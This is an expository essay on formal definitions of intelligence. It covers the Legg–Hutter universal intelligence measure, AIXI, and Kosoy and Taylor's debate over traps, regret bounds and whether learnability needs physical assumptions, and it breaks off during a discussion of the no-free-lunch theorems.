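# Should a theory of intelligence be built on the physics of our universe or on a universal prior over programs?

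## How intelligence can be measured over all possible programs

A mathematical theory can define intelligence as success across every world that a computer could simulate, or as success in the one world that exists. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula for the wider definition. It scores any system, living or artificial, by its average success over all computable worlds, with the simplest worlds counting most. Critics of this approach point out that brains and machines only have to act in our universe, where the same laws hold everywhere and causes work on what is near them. A theory that omits those facts may fail to explain why intelligence is useful at all.

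The dispute is partly about what the word "intelligence" means. It is also about which worlds a learner might be in, because what anyone can prove about the learner and how much experience it will need both depend on that.

### Agents, environments and priors

Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this precise, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward.

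Their example is a betting game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player calls the number of heads before the coins settle. A correct call wins both coins. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. In the formal theory, the environment is a process that takes in actions (the calls) and returns observations (how the coins fell) and rewards (a dollar or nothing). A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history, such as "always call one head". If the coins are fair, that policy wins half the rounds, while "always call two" wins a quarter. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, "always call two" wins more often.

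The player doesn't know which kind of coins is in play, so they start from a prior, the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has any data. A player might give 90% to fair coins and 10% to loaded coins that land heads four times in five. After two rounds of double heads, the probability that the coins are loaded has risen to 42%, and calling one head is still slightly better. A third double head raises it to 65%, and now the player should call two. A player who differed only in starting at 50-50 would have called two from the first round.

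Legg and Hutter used reward to stand in for a goal because they did not want to assume that an agent understands instructions. Trainers use treats in the same way to get dogs to do tricks. The dog is only after the treat, but pursuing it serves whatever goal the trainer has.

They also require that the total reward an environment ever gives is at most 1, a condition the formula will need. A game that pays a dollar a round forever breaks this rule, so the coin game will instead pay $0.50 for a correct call in round one, $0.25 in round two, and so on. Against fair coins, "always call one" then has an expected total of 0.5 and "always call two" a total of 0.25. It is more common to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but that factor limits how far ahead the agent looks (about 20 steps at a factor of 0.95). Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for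 chess, and whatever the limit, some task requires looking further.

### Why every computable world

Legg and Hutter wanted their "wide range of environments" to be as wide as possible. They were looking for a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, which differ in their senses, bodies and goals, and a test built around any one of these would favour it over the rest. They also think breadth separates intelligence from mere skill. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

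The measure includes only computable environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate. Other environments cannot be described in a finite space or run as tests on a computer, and most of them contain little pattern for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, because the program only has to calculate probabilities, not predict exact outcomes. For a fair coin, a very short program can state that each toss has a one-half probability of heads, though no program is likely to print the exact sequence of tosses in advance.

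To the objection that the real universe may not be computable, Legg and Hutter reply that no law in standard physics, including quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense. Even if someone found an exception, they argue, a computable approximation would still be extremely accurate over a huge range of situations. This answer is reasonable, but it appeals to physics, so a definition meant to assume as little as possible about our world still depends slightly on one fact about it.

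### Programs, complexity and the universal prior

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight in an average, so the proposal is to give simpler ones more weight. This requires a way to measure simplicity.

The measurement uses a universal machine as its reference. This is a computer that can run every program, including programs that imitate other computers. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine if we ignore its memory limits. With the right software, for example, it can behave exactly like a forty-year-old games console. A basic pocket calculator isn't universal, because no sequence of key presses will make it play chess.

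The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. A string of a trillion zeros takes a trillion bits to write out, but a program that prints a zero a trillion times needs only about 40 bits for the number and a few more for the loop, so the string is very simple. A typical string of random bits has no such shortcut, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program that saves more than ten bits. The complexity of an environment is the complexity of the rule that gives its probabilities. Complexity depends on the machine, but changing machines adds at most the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one.

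A universal prior weights programs by their complexity, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The halving comes from the odds of producing a program if you wrote it by tossing a fair coin for every bit, which are one in eight for a particular three-bit program and one in 1,024 for a particular ten-bit program. Ray Solomonoff devised the idea in the 1960s and used it to predict sequences of data. His prior covers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

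*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) illustrates the universal prior with a typical intelligence-test question, which asks what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling rule takes 12 bits to program and the polynomial takes 40. The universal prior then favours 10 over 58 by 2²⁸ to 1, or about 270 million to one. The polynomial still has a nonzero probability, so if the next number is 58, the doubling rule is ruled out and the polynomial remains possible, along with any other rules that fit.

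A universal prior gives more weight to simpler programs. This expresses Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, in mathematical form. Legg and Hutter think rational people already follow this advice, and they note that intelligence tests count 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for their definition of intelligence.

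### The Legg–Hutter formula

With those pieces in place the definition fits on a line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which the formula treats purely as a policy. What goes on inside it makes no difference.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment in bits, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. An environment of 3 bits has weight 1/8.
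- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

A world's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex world where the agent gets full reward whatever it does. This world has a tiny weight because it is complex, even though no world is easier.

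To see how the sum behaves, suppose there are two agents and only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 10 bits. Agent A does very well in the simple environment and badly in the complex one, while Agent B does moderately well in the simple environment and perfectly in the complex one.

| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | A's contribution | B's contribution |
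| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.0625 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| Sum | | | | 0.113 | 0.063 |

A plain average would put B ahead, 0.75 to 0.5, but the formula puts A ahead by almost two to one. The simple world decides the ranking because the complex world's program is seven bits longer, which makes its weight 128 times smaller, so B's perfect score there adds little to its total. This result may not generalise, since there can be many more complex worlds than simple ones. If B had the same advantage in 57 different ten-bit worlds, their combined weight would be enough to put B ahead.

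Suppose the agents actually live in the ten-bit world. It would then seem odd to call A the more intelligent. But an example from Legg and Hutter supports the opposite view. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering yes, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player has settled on yes. Unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. The dim player's policy does better in that world, yet nobody would call it the more intelligent one, so intelligence cannot be only success in one particular world.

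The story is a good argument against judging intelligence by a single lucky outcome, but it gives weaker support to the claim that every computable world should count. "Yes" is the clever answer in round thirteen because patterns of this sort usually continue, and a critic can say that what matters is that they usually continue in our universe. The story shows that assessing intelligence requires a range of possible worlds and some weights on them, but it doesn't show which weights to use.

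Legg and Hutter also check that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses every regularity. Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight. An agent that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation beats both. It still fails on a toy playground slide, where sitting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down on the next turn gives a large one. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of sitting for two turns. An agent that plans two turns ahead discovers this, so it ranks higher still. The ordering is believable, but it comes from argument. Nobody has calculated these scores, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

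### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter show that the formula's weighted sum over all environments equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the computable ones in proportion to their weights. The weights used to score an agent can therefore also serve as the agent's own prior over which environment it is in. An agent that plans perfectly under that prior gets the highest possible score by construction.

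That agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 and wrote as a single equation in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012). AIXI keeps every program that, given the actions taken so far, reproduces exactly the observations and rewards received so far. It weights each of these programs by one half to the power of the program's length. For every course of action available up to the end of its life, AIXI computes what each program predicts and takes the weighted average of the future rewards, assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step. It then takes the first action of the best plan and observes the result. It learns only by discarding the programs that predicted something else, and it repeats the process with those that remain.

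Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux. The paper still treats the score as a quantity that more computing power and data can in principle raise, given the right algorithms. Hutter reports that one of the scaled-down versions of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. That version used a far narrower family of models than all programs, so its success is evidence for the general approach of learning a model and planning with it, but only weak evidence for the universal prior.

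The theory's guarantees also have limits. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. That condition excludes environments where a single wrong step does permanent damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a later result that AIXI may never come to act optimally if its universal prior is badly chosen.

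### Where physics could come in

AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of our world. Hutter imagines it installed in a humanoid robot, where it would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch, and he remarks that without a teacher at the start the robot would run out of battery. There are broadly three positions on whether this lack of knowledge is a strength or a gap in a theory of intelligence.

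Legg and Hutter define intelligence using the universal prior alone. Physics is then another thing for an agent to learn, like the bias of a coin, and their definition would be the same in a universe with different laws.

Another position makes physics part of the definition of intelligence. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2025) grounds intelligence in irreversible information processing by systems subject to conservation laws, which fix the total of some quantity, such as energy. It is not obvious how this theory would apply to a computable world in which nothing is conserved, even if a short program generates that world.

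The compromise is a universal prior that favors environments like ours. The sum still includes every computable environment, but those that share features with our world, such as having the same laws at all places and times, get more weight than their program length alone would give them.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the ten-bit world in the earlier example of agents A and B is the one with our physics. Under the universal prior alone, A wins, 0.113 to 0.063. If the definition admits only worlds with our physics, it excludes the three-bit world and B wins, 1.0 to 0.1. Under a tilted prior, B overtakes A once the tilt increases the ten-bit world's weight about 57-fold, which is equivalent to shortening its program by a little under six bits.

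## Why a learner needs an assumption about its world

An agent can have the highest possible Legg–Hutter score and still fail completely in the world it lives in, because the score averages over many environments. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher on the mathematics of safe AI, published a research programme that treats this as a defect. She defined intelligence as the ability to make choices that effectively promote an agent's goals in an environment it does not fully know. On that view, a theory of intelligence should include some guarantee of success, and she argued that proving one requires an assumption about the environment.

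The main respondent in the comments on her essay was Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. Taylor agreed that some assumption was necessary, and gave the example that physical laws are the same throughout space and time. The two disagreed about whether the assumption belongs in the definition of intelligence, and about what an agent could expect from it.

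### Regret and learnable classes

Kosoy measures success by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. In the notation of the Legg–Hutter formula:

Regret(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ)

Here V*(μ) is the highest expected reward that any policy could get in environment μ, and V(π, μ) is what policy π gets.

A machine has a red button and a blue button. One pays a dollar at every press and the other never pays. A player who doesn't know which one pays can press red once and switch to blue if nothing comes out. This strategy loses at most one dollar, however long the game lasts. That is at most 5% of what an informed player would earn over 20 presses, and at most 0.1% over 1,000 presses.

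Kosoy's formal version has no set number of rounds. It multiplies rewards by a fixed factor, γ (gamma), for each step of delay, and scales the total to be at most 1. Losing the first round then lowers the total by 1 − γ, which is 5% when γ is 0.95 and 0.1% when γ is 0.999. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more and the agent's regret shrinks to zero.

A set of environments is a learnable class if a single learning method achieves this in all of them. The method can depend on γ, but not on which environment the agent is in. The two versions of the machine, one where red pays and one where blue pays, are a learnable class. Any set with only one environment is trivially learnable, because the method can be the best policy for that environment.

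### Two buttons and no test

Kosoy's counterexample is a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends the agent to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent has no way to check which is which. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to hell. The button that leads to heaven is A in world X and B in world Y.

Suppose heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, and the agent presses A with probability p and B otherwise. In world X its expected value is p, but it could have had 1, so its regret is 1 − p. In world Y its regret is p. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half. An agent that always presses A has no regret in X but a regret of 1 in Y. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of one half in both worlds, and no policy has a better worst case.

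More intelligence wouldn't help, since there is nothing to work out. More patience wouldn't help either, because hell is permanent, so the loss doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1. The set of all computable environments contains both X and Y, so it isn't learnable. Every agent, including AIXI, loses at least half of the attainable reward in some computable world.

Pressing the wrong button is a trap, an action that permanently loses a substantial part of the attainable long-term value. Taylor asked whether a theory that assumes there are no traps would exclude every world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since an increase in disorder is permanent in such a world. Kosoy replied that an action is a trap only if some other action would have done better. If the universe will eventually run down whatever anyone does, its running down does not make any of an agent's actions a trap.

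She also pointed out that, under this definition, an environment can have no trap even though half the agents in it end up in hell. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven. There is now one environment instead of two, and no policy can average more than one half in it. Every agent that presses a button gets that average, so its regret is zero and there is no trap. This means that whether a world has traps depends partly on what the theorist counts as the agent's ignorance and what as chance, so the claim that our world has few traps is harder to state precisely than it looks.

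### From the buttons to an assumption

Kosoy argues that if a definition is to explain why intelligence is effective, agents that meet it must do well in the environments it covers. No agent does well in all computable environments, so the definition must cover fewer of them or treat them differently, and that requires an assumption about the world.

A defender of Legg and Hutter can reject the demand that an intelligent agent do well in every world, because their definition only requires it to do well on average. An agent that is 90% sure of world X will press A and expect a reward of 0.9, and if it goes to hell, it was unlucky. Taylor took a similar view of the buttons. She would keep both worlds as possibilities, give up the guarantee of near-optimal performance, and have the agent do what is best under its prior. She thought such guarantees can apply to bounded optimisation problems but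 not to steering a civilisation.

Kosoy answered that agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds because of what she calls Bayesian paranoia. Her example is an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. Suppose the agent gets 0.90 if it never lifts the arm, 0.91 if it lifts it and no harm follows, and 0 if it goes to hell. It should then keep its arm down whenever it gives hell a probability above about 1.1%. If it starts at 2%, it never lifts the arm and never sees any evidence about what would happen, so its estimate stays at 2%. Leaving one arm unused does little harm, but an agent with similar suspicions about most of its possible actions would hardly do anything, and this would be the correct choice under its own prior.

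### A favourable world

To work out what the assumption should be, Kosoy's essay considered where people get their knowledge of traps. Children explore freely while their parents keep them away from lethal mistakes, and the parents learned about many of those dangers from their own parents. Genes carry some knowledge from further back. But humanity as a whole had nobody to warn it, so not all of this knowledge can have been passed down.

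Kosoy's tentative explanation was that humanity lives in a relatively favourable environment. It is hard for one person or a small group to ruin things for everyone, and large groups rarely coordinate on trying something unusual. Each human life is roughly one trial in a long series, and most trials can fail without ending the series. She applied the same reasoning to evolution, which has produced new genes for billions of years. None has yet destroyed all life, which suggested to her that large-scale destruction is difficult.

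Taylor found this too optimistic. She said that most species have gone extinct, and that people have to keep thinking about nuclear war to avoid it, because they can't learn about it by trial and error. She added that people dealt with the danger of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, using scientific knowledge that no one could have discovered alone in a lifetime. Kosoy didn't think CFCs were much evidence, because governments acted only after some damage was visible and no small group could have used the gases to kill everyone. Kosoy also said she wanted to describe the kind of world where agents learn enough about a trap before they reach it, rather than by trial and error.

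One version of this involves a series of increasingly powerful learners, such as evolution, then humanity, then a single person. The weakest learner rarely falls into traps, and its observations make the next one safe enough to run. If the weakest falls into a trap at most once in a million steps, running it for 1,000 steps carries a risk of at most 0.1%. The assumption is that observations from those 1,000 steps are enough for the next learner to fall into traps rarely too, and so on up the series.

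Kosoy herself found two problems with this. Any learnable class has a policy that avoids its traps, namely the learning method itself, so the condition excludes very little unless one also limits how much computing the weakest learner can do. And saying that people will know enough by the time they face a danger may only restate the assumption that their prior is learnable, which the theory was supposed to explain.

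### The optimistic prior

Kosoy then suggested an equation. It starts with a universal prior and moves probability towards the worlds where the agent would do well:

ξ(μ) = (1/Z) × ξ₀(μ) × exp(β × [V(π_ξ, μ) − V*(μ)])

- ξ₀(μ) (xi-nought) is the ordinary universal prior's probability for environment μ.
- ξ(μ) is the new, optimistic probability.
- π_ξ is the policy of an agent that plans using the optimistic prior but sometimes makes random errors. A parameter θ (theta) sets how many.
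- V(π_ξ, μ) − V*(μ) is that agent's regret in μ with a minus sign. It is zero if the agent does perfectly there and negative otherwise.
- β (beta) sets how strongly regret counts against a world. At zero, the optimistic prior is the same as the ordinary one.
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The agent's policy depends on its prior, and the prior depends on how well that policy would do, so a solution is a fixed point, meaning a prior and a policy that are consistent with each other. Kosoy compared it to a cooperative game in which one player picks the world, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret.

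Suppose the left-arm agent lifts its arm, with β set to 4 and the random errors left out. Its regret is zero in the harmless world and 0.90 in the dangerous one. The equation then divides the odds of the dangerous world by e^3.6, or about 37, which lowers its probability from 2% to 0.06%. That is well below 1.1%, so lifting the arm is now the right decision, which is consistent with the assumption that the agent lifts it.

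Unfortunately, the paranoid agent is also a solution. If it keeps the arm down, it loses nothing in the dangerous world and 0.01 in the harmless one, and the probability of danger rises very slightly, to 2.1%. Kosoy suggested that one might accept only solutions that no other solution improves on for both players, which would exclude the paranoid one here because its expected regret is higher. Random errors also help, because an agent that occasionally lifts its arm by accident loses much more in the dangerous world than in the harmless one, which lowers the dangerous world's probability.

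The two-button case is harder. Suppose the agent starts with equal odds but leans towards A and presses it 95% of the time. With β still at 4, the equation makes world X about 37 times as likely as world Y, or 97% to 3%, and an agent with those beliefs should press A. But an agent that leans towards B can reason the same way, so the equation can produce confidence in either button without any evidence.

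Taylor called the proposal a hack. She objected that an agent with this prior assumes the world is good to it in some unexplained way, when it should use what is known about how the world works. She compared this to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. The button calculation supports her, since the equation makes the agent confident without a mechanism to justify that confidence. Kosoy, however, offered the equation only as a possible way to formalise optimism, and left open how to choose β and θ.

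### Features of our universe that help

Taylor thought there was something like a theory of gravity to find. She listed features of our universe that let agents avoid many traps, and said she had no elegant theory of them yet.

The laws of physics are the same at all places and times. If they weren't, someone who saw a neighbour die from eating a mushroom would learn nothing about the same kind of mushroom in the next wood. Taylor also noted that large things often behave like small ones. A nation has a lot in common with a city, so people can try a policy in a city first and limit the damage if it fails.

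Other features on the list limit how far damage spreads. Physical laws act locally, and most predictable effects of a local action stay local and eventually dissipate, for example into heat. A campfire heats what is near it, but by the next day it has made almost no difference to anything a mile away. Taylor thought the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance changes the weather weeks later, supported her view. Nobody can predict which storm a butterfly will cause, so an agent can treat such effects as random noise and doesn't have to plan around them. Some effects dissipate only partly. An earthquake has many immediate consequences, but in the long run it is mostly enough to know how much it harmed people's health and disrupted production in the area.

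A computer is one obvious exception, since changing one character of a program can change everything the program does. Taylor observed that small changes with large, predictable effects often occur in systems that some agent built and maintains. At least some agents can then understand important things about how the system works. For example, they can learn that a button is dangerous by asking an engineer or reading the manual.

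Other agents help in further ways. Evolution gave animals genes that tended to keep their ancestors alive, and engineers give an AI system code that they expect to be useful, so both start with beliefs that carry information about their world. Many copies of an agent can also try different strategies, and the successful copies can take over the resources of those that failed. This protects the group but not the failed copies. Finally, agents whose interests are aligned with their neighbours' will mostly get help from them, as children do when their parents make a home safe.

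These features don't rule out the two-button panel. Anyone could make something close to it from two unmarked bottles, one of water and one of poison. But in our universe there is usually a clue to which is which, such as a smell, a residue, or the person who filled the bottles. So the features make most traps predictable but don't remove them. Kosoy needs more than this for a theorem, because a learner that is guaranteed to do well must also cope with bottles that come with no clue.

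### What evolution might have supplied

The principles on the list seemed reasonable to Kosoy, and she tried to restate them in a form she could use in a theorem. She expected evolution to give animals a prior that is a good lossy compression of physics. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, throws away detail that makes little difference in use. The prior would keep the patterns that a brain with limited computing power can use.

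She said such a prior must meet three conditions. It must be simple, or evolution would have trouble finding it. It must be approximately learnable, or assigning high probability to the true environment would not lead to good performance. And it must assign high probability to the true environment, which she measured by KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record what happens using the prior's predictions instead of the true probabilities. For a fair coin, a prior that gives heads 60% needs about 0.03 extra bits per toss, while one that gives heads 99% needs about 2.3.

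She argued that locality, dissipation and the presence of other agents all suggest that our world is effectively reversible, meaning that humanity as a whole can recover from what it does, provided that nobody pushes too hard in an unusual direction. This would help because an agent loses only time on mistakes it can undo. If a learner makes 50 mistakes and needs 100 steps to recover from each, it loses 5,000 steps, which is half a percent of a life of a million steps. In a world with a trap, the learner can lose all its remaining steps to a single mistake.

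As Taylor had noted, large-scale physics isn't reversible, and a smashed cup doesn't reassemble itself. Kosoy replied that the world can still behave as if it were reversible while it has a reliable source of usable energy, like the sun, which lets people make another cup and lets forests grow back after a fire. The theory might even allow permanent damage if it stays in one place and there is plenty of room elsewhere. The weak point is the condition about not pushing too hard, because technology lets people push harder. The nuclear weapons that worried Taylor are a case where recovery might fail.

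Kosoy also suggested that analytic functions are common in nature. These are smooth functions, such as x² or the sine function, whose exact values on any small interval determine their values everywhere. Programs in general lack this property. A program with an "if" clause can return x² for every number up to a million and zero after that, and no amount of studying its outputs below a million would reveal the change. If the laws of our world are mostly analytic, an agent can use what it learns nearby to infer something about places it has never been.

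Analyticity doesn't narrow a learner's predictions much by itself, attractive as the assumption is. The rules that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and with 58 in the previous section are both polynomials, and all polynomials are analytic. An analytic function's values on a whole interval determine the function, but its values at four points don't. A real learner has only a limited number of imprecise measurements, so it would still need a reason to prefer the simpler curve. Kosoy thought analyticity might also be related to why neural networks work, though she noted that a popular component of those networks is not analytic.

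Kosoy's essay also suggested another assumption, the separation of scales. Physicists could study falling bodies and steam engines without knowing string theory, and she doubted that they would have got very far if they had needed to understand the smallest scale first. She hoped to use this idea to prove results about agents that learn a world level by level. In a favourable world of this kind, the early levels would be safe to learn and would reveal enough to predict the traps in the later ones. Such proofs might also answer Taylor's complaint that people avoid dangers by thinking. Most known regret bounds assume long trial and error, and Kosoy agreed that this was unsatisfactory because a learner with a good model should be able to get some things right the first time.

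### Is it enough that evolution found a good prior?

Taylor proposed a simpler account, in which an animal runs something like AIXI with a simple prior that suits our world. Many simple priors are possible, and evolution produces animals with many different ones, so it is no coincidence that some animals ended up with one that works. This account doesn't require intelligence to be effective in most environments, or its definition to include physics.

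Kosoy objected that a theory hasn't fully captured the concept of intelligence if an agent's success in our world doesn't follow from it. People worry that a badly designed AI would kill them in our actual universe. She also wanted to explain why intelligent animals outcompete animals that run on instinct, and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. Both are easier to explain if intelligence works in most of the environments the theory allows.

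Her essay treats the breadth of human ability as evidence for a simple general method behind intelligence. Humans evolved in prehistoric surroundings and later landed on the moon. If intelligence were many unrelated tricks, each for a particular ancestral problem, it would be astonishing that they also worked for spaceflight. If there is a simple general method, trial and error had a fair chance of finding it, and it would then work on new problems too. One commenter preferred an intermediate view, in which many innovations each help a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy found that plausible, but suspected that only a few would matter for the broad measures of performance she cared about.

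Either way, the old surroundings and the new ones must have something in common. Appealing to evolution does not remove this requirement, because natural selection is itself a kind of learner that keeps whatever worked in the past. If the laws changed at random from one valley to the next, selection could fit animals to one valley, but they would die in another. By contrast, the law of gravity that applied on the way to the moon had always governed thrown stones. Selection can explain how brains got a suitable prior, but only if the world is already regular enough that what worked in the past also works in new surroundings.

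Taylor accepted most of this point. She agreed that something has to explain why any simple prior works well in our world, and that Bayesianism, the theory of updating a prior on evidence, can't prove that one will. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing physics, if physics is simple enough. She saw no similar argument for bounded agents, which have limited computing time and memory. She still held that evolution selects the prior, and that the prior's success is therefore not an accident.

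I would separate two claims here.

Kosoy's demand for an explanation can be met without changing the definition of intelligence. Someone could keep the Legg–Hutter definition and add a separate claim that agents with high scores tend to do well in our universe. The physical assumption would then be part of that claim rather than the definition. This doesn't give her the guarantee she wants for a particular AI system, which would depend on the physical assumption being true.

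Kosoy also argued from the history of science. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemistry arguably knew too little to be certain that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they went ahead and were fine. Apart from Edward Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, she knew of no serious concern about a physics experiment before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. She concluded that some optimism before having evidence is probably correct. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record an experiment that destroyed the world.

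The difficulty of computation gives Kosoy a better reason to restrict the set of worlds. Even with a handful of simple hypotheses, finding the exactly optimal policy under a prior can take an infeasible amount of computation. For some learnable classes, methods that need much less computation come close. One is posterior sampling, where the agent picks a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then updates its beliefs. She suspected, without proof, that nothing similar is possible in general.

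Taylor objected that such methods are dangerous if the assumption is wrong. Suppose an AI gives a 5% probability to a world where nuclear war is good, perhaps because it would get rid of other destructive technologies for a long time. With posterior sampling, the AI would start a war with 5% probability in each period. If its beliefs stayed the same, a war would be more likely than not after 14 periods. Kosoy replied that a suitable agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, while still following its initial, peaceful policy, because that policy would lose value faster if the hypothesis were true. She suggested that someone might be able to formalise this, but didn't do so herself. Taylor expected near-optimal learning to be unsafe in our world. Judging by this example, an agent that merely assumes there are no traps is worse off than one that knows it might be wrong.

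### Kosoy's later position

Kosoy restated her programme in 2023, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and described its overall spirit as similar to that of 2018. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said the theory should come down to mathematics plus whatever properties of real phenomena one wants to assume. Those properties need empirical input, she said, but people already understand physics very well, so they plausibly have enough information to do the rest by mathematics.

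In the same interview she said she is looking for a "frugal universal prior", one rich enough to capture a very wide variety of phenomena but restricted enough for an efficient algorithm to learn from it. She expects one to exist partly because neural networks succeed. Learning is provably infeasible for arbitrary data, even when the network could represent the right answer exactly, yet networks learn from text, sound and images. She infers that the world has some general properties that make it learnable. Her guesses are that things are made of parts and that processes at different scales of space and time can be studied separately. She also says that nobody has a theory that explains this.

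The guarantee has become more flexible. A commenter, apparently Kosoy, argues under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the prior, so a few terrible worlds are tolerable if they are improbable enough. In the two-button problem with equal odds, Bayesian regret is one half whatever the agent does. If the prior gives that problem only 1% of its probability, the problem adds only 0.005 to the average. This standard is closer to Legg and Hutter's averaging than the demand for success in every environment was, but the assumption about the world now lies in which priors count as "natural".

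Averages under a prior also depend on the prior covering the truth. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, gives the example of a stream of bits in which the agent knows nothing about the bits that arrive on odd days. An ordinary Bayesian agent might assume that ones and zeros are equally likely on those days, and its prior is wrong if a third of those bits are really ones. In Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. Her later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, covers agents that are part of the physical world. An infra-Bayesian agent can assume a few regularities and leave the rest of the world open, which suits a physical prior that is only roughly right.

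The recent work that Kosoy listed as of April 2026 is still mainly learning theory for general decision problems, including regret bounds for agents that use such sets of distributions. The frugal universal prior, which would list the physical regularities an agent may rely on, remains a goal of the programme.

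## Whether a preference for simple programs is assumption enough

Kosoy and Taylor agreed that a learner needs some assumption about its world. Legg and Hutter's defenders can reply that the universal prior already includes one, because it gives more weight to worlds that short programs can describe. If that assumption is enough for learning to work, a theory of intelligence can leave physics out.

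Much of the argument concerns the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. Roughly, they show that if every possible problem counts equally, no learning method predicts better than any other. People often cite them as proof that a learner needs knowledge of its particular domain.

### Three boxes

Three closed boxes, A, B and C, each hold either a coin or nothing. There are eight possible arrangements, from 000 to 111, where 1 stands for a coin and 0 for an empty box. A player opens A and B and has to predict C. The table shows in which arrangements each of three prediction rules is right.

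| A and B | Arrangements that fit | "C is like B" is right in | "C is unlike B" is right in | "C has a coin" is right in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 | 111 |

Every rule is right in four of the eight arrangements. Whatever the player finds in A and B, exactly two arrangements still fit, and they differ only in C, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. Tossing a coin does equally well on average.

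The proof uses a uniform average when it counts those two remaining arrangements equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the general result in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Under equal weights, a learner can't use the labels it has seen to predict the ones it hasn't, so with ten possible labels every learner gets 90% of new cases wrong on average. They point out that this is strange, since after 1,000 years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue.

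Unequal weights can change the result. Suppose 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six arrangements 1/12 each. Then "C is like B" is right two thirds of the time. But unequal weights don't always help. If 110 and 111 have a probability of 35% each and the other six 5% each, box C is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the player sees in A and B.

### The same result for intelligence scores

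Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a similar result for scores like Legg and Hutter's. His environments are finite-state machines, each a finite table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for every combination of state and action. Hibbard included every machine whose number of states falls in a chosen range, gave equal weight to all machines of the same size, and required that no machine ever return to a state it has left.

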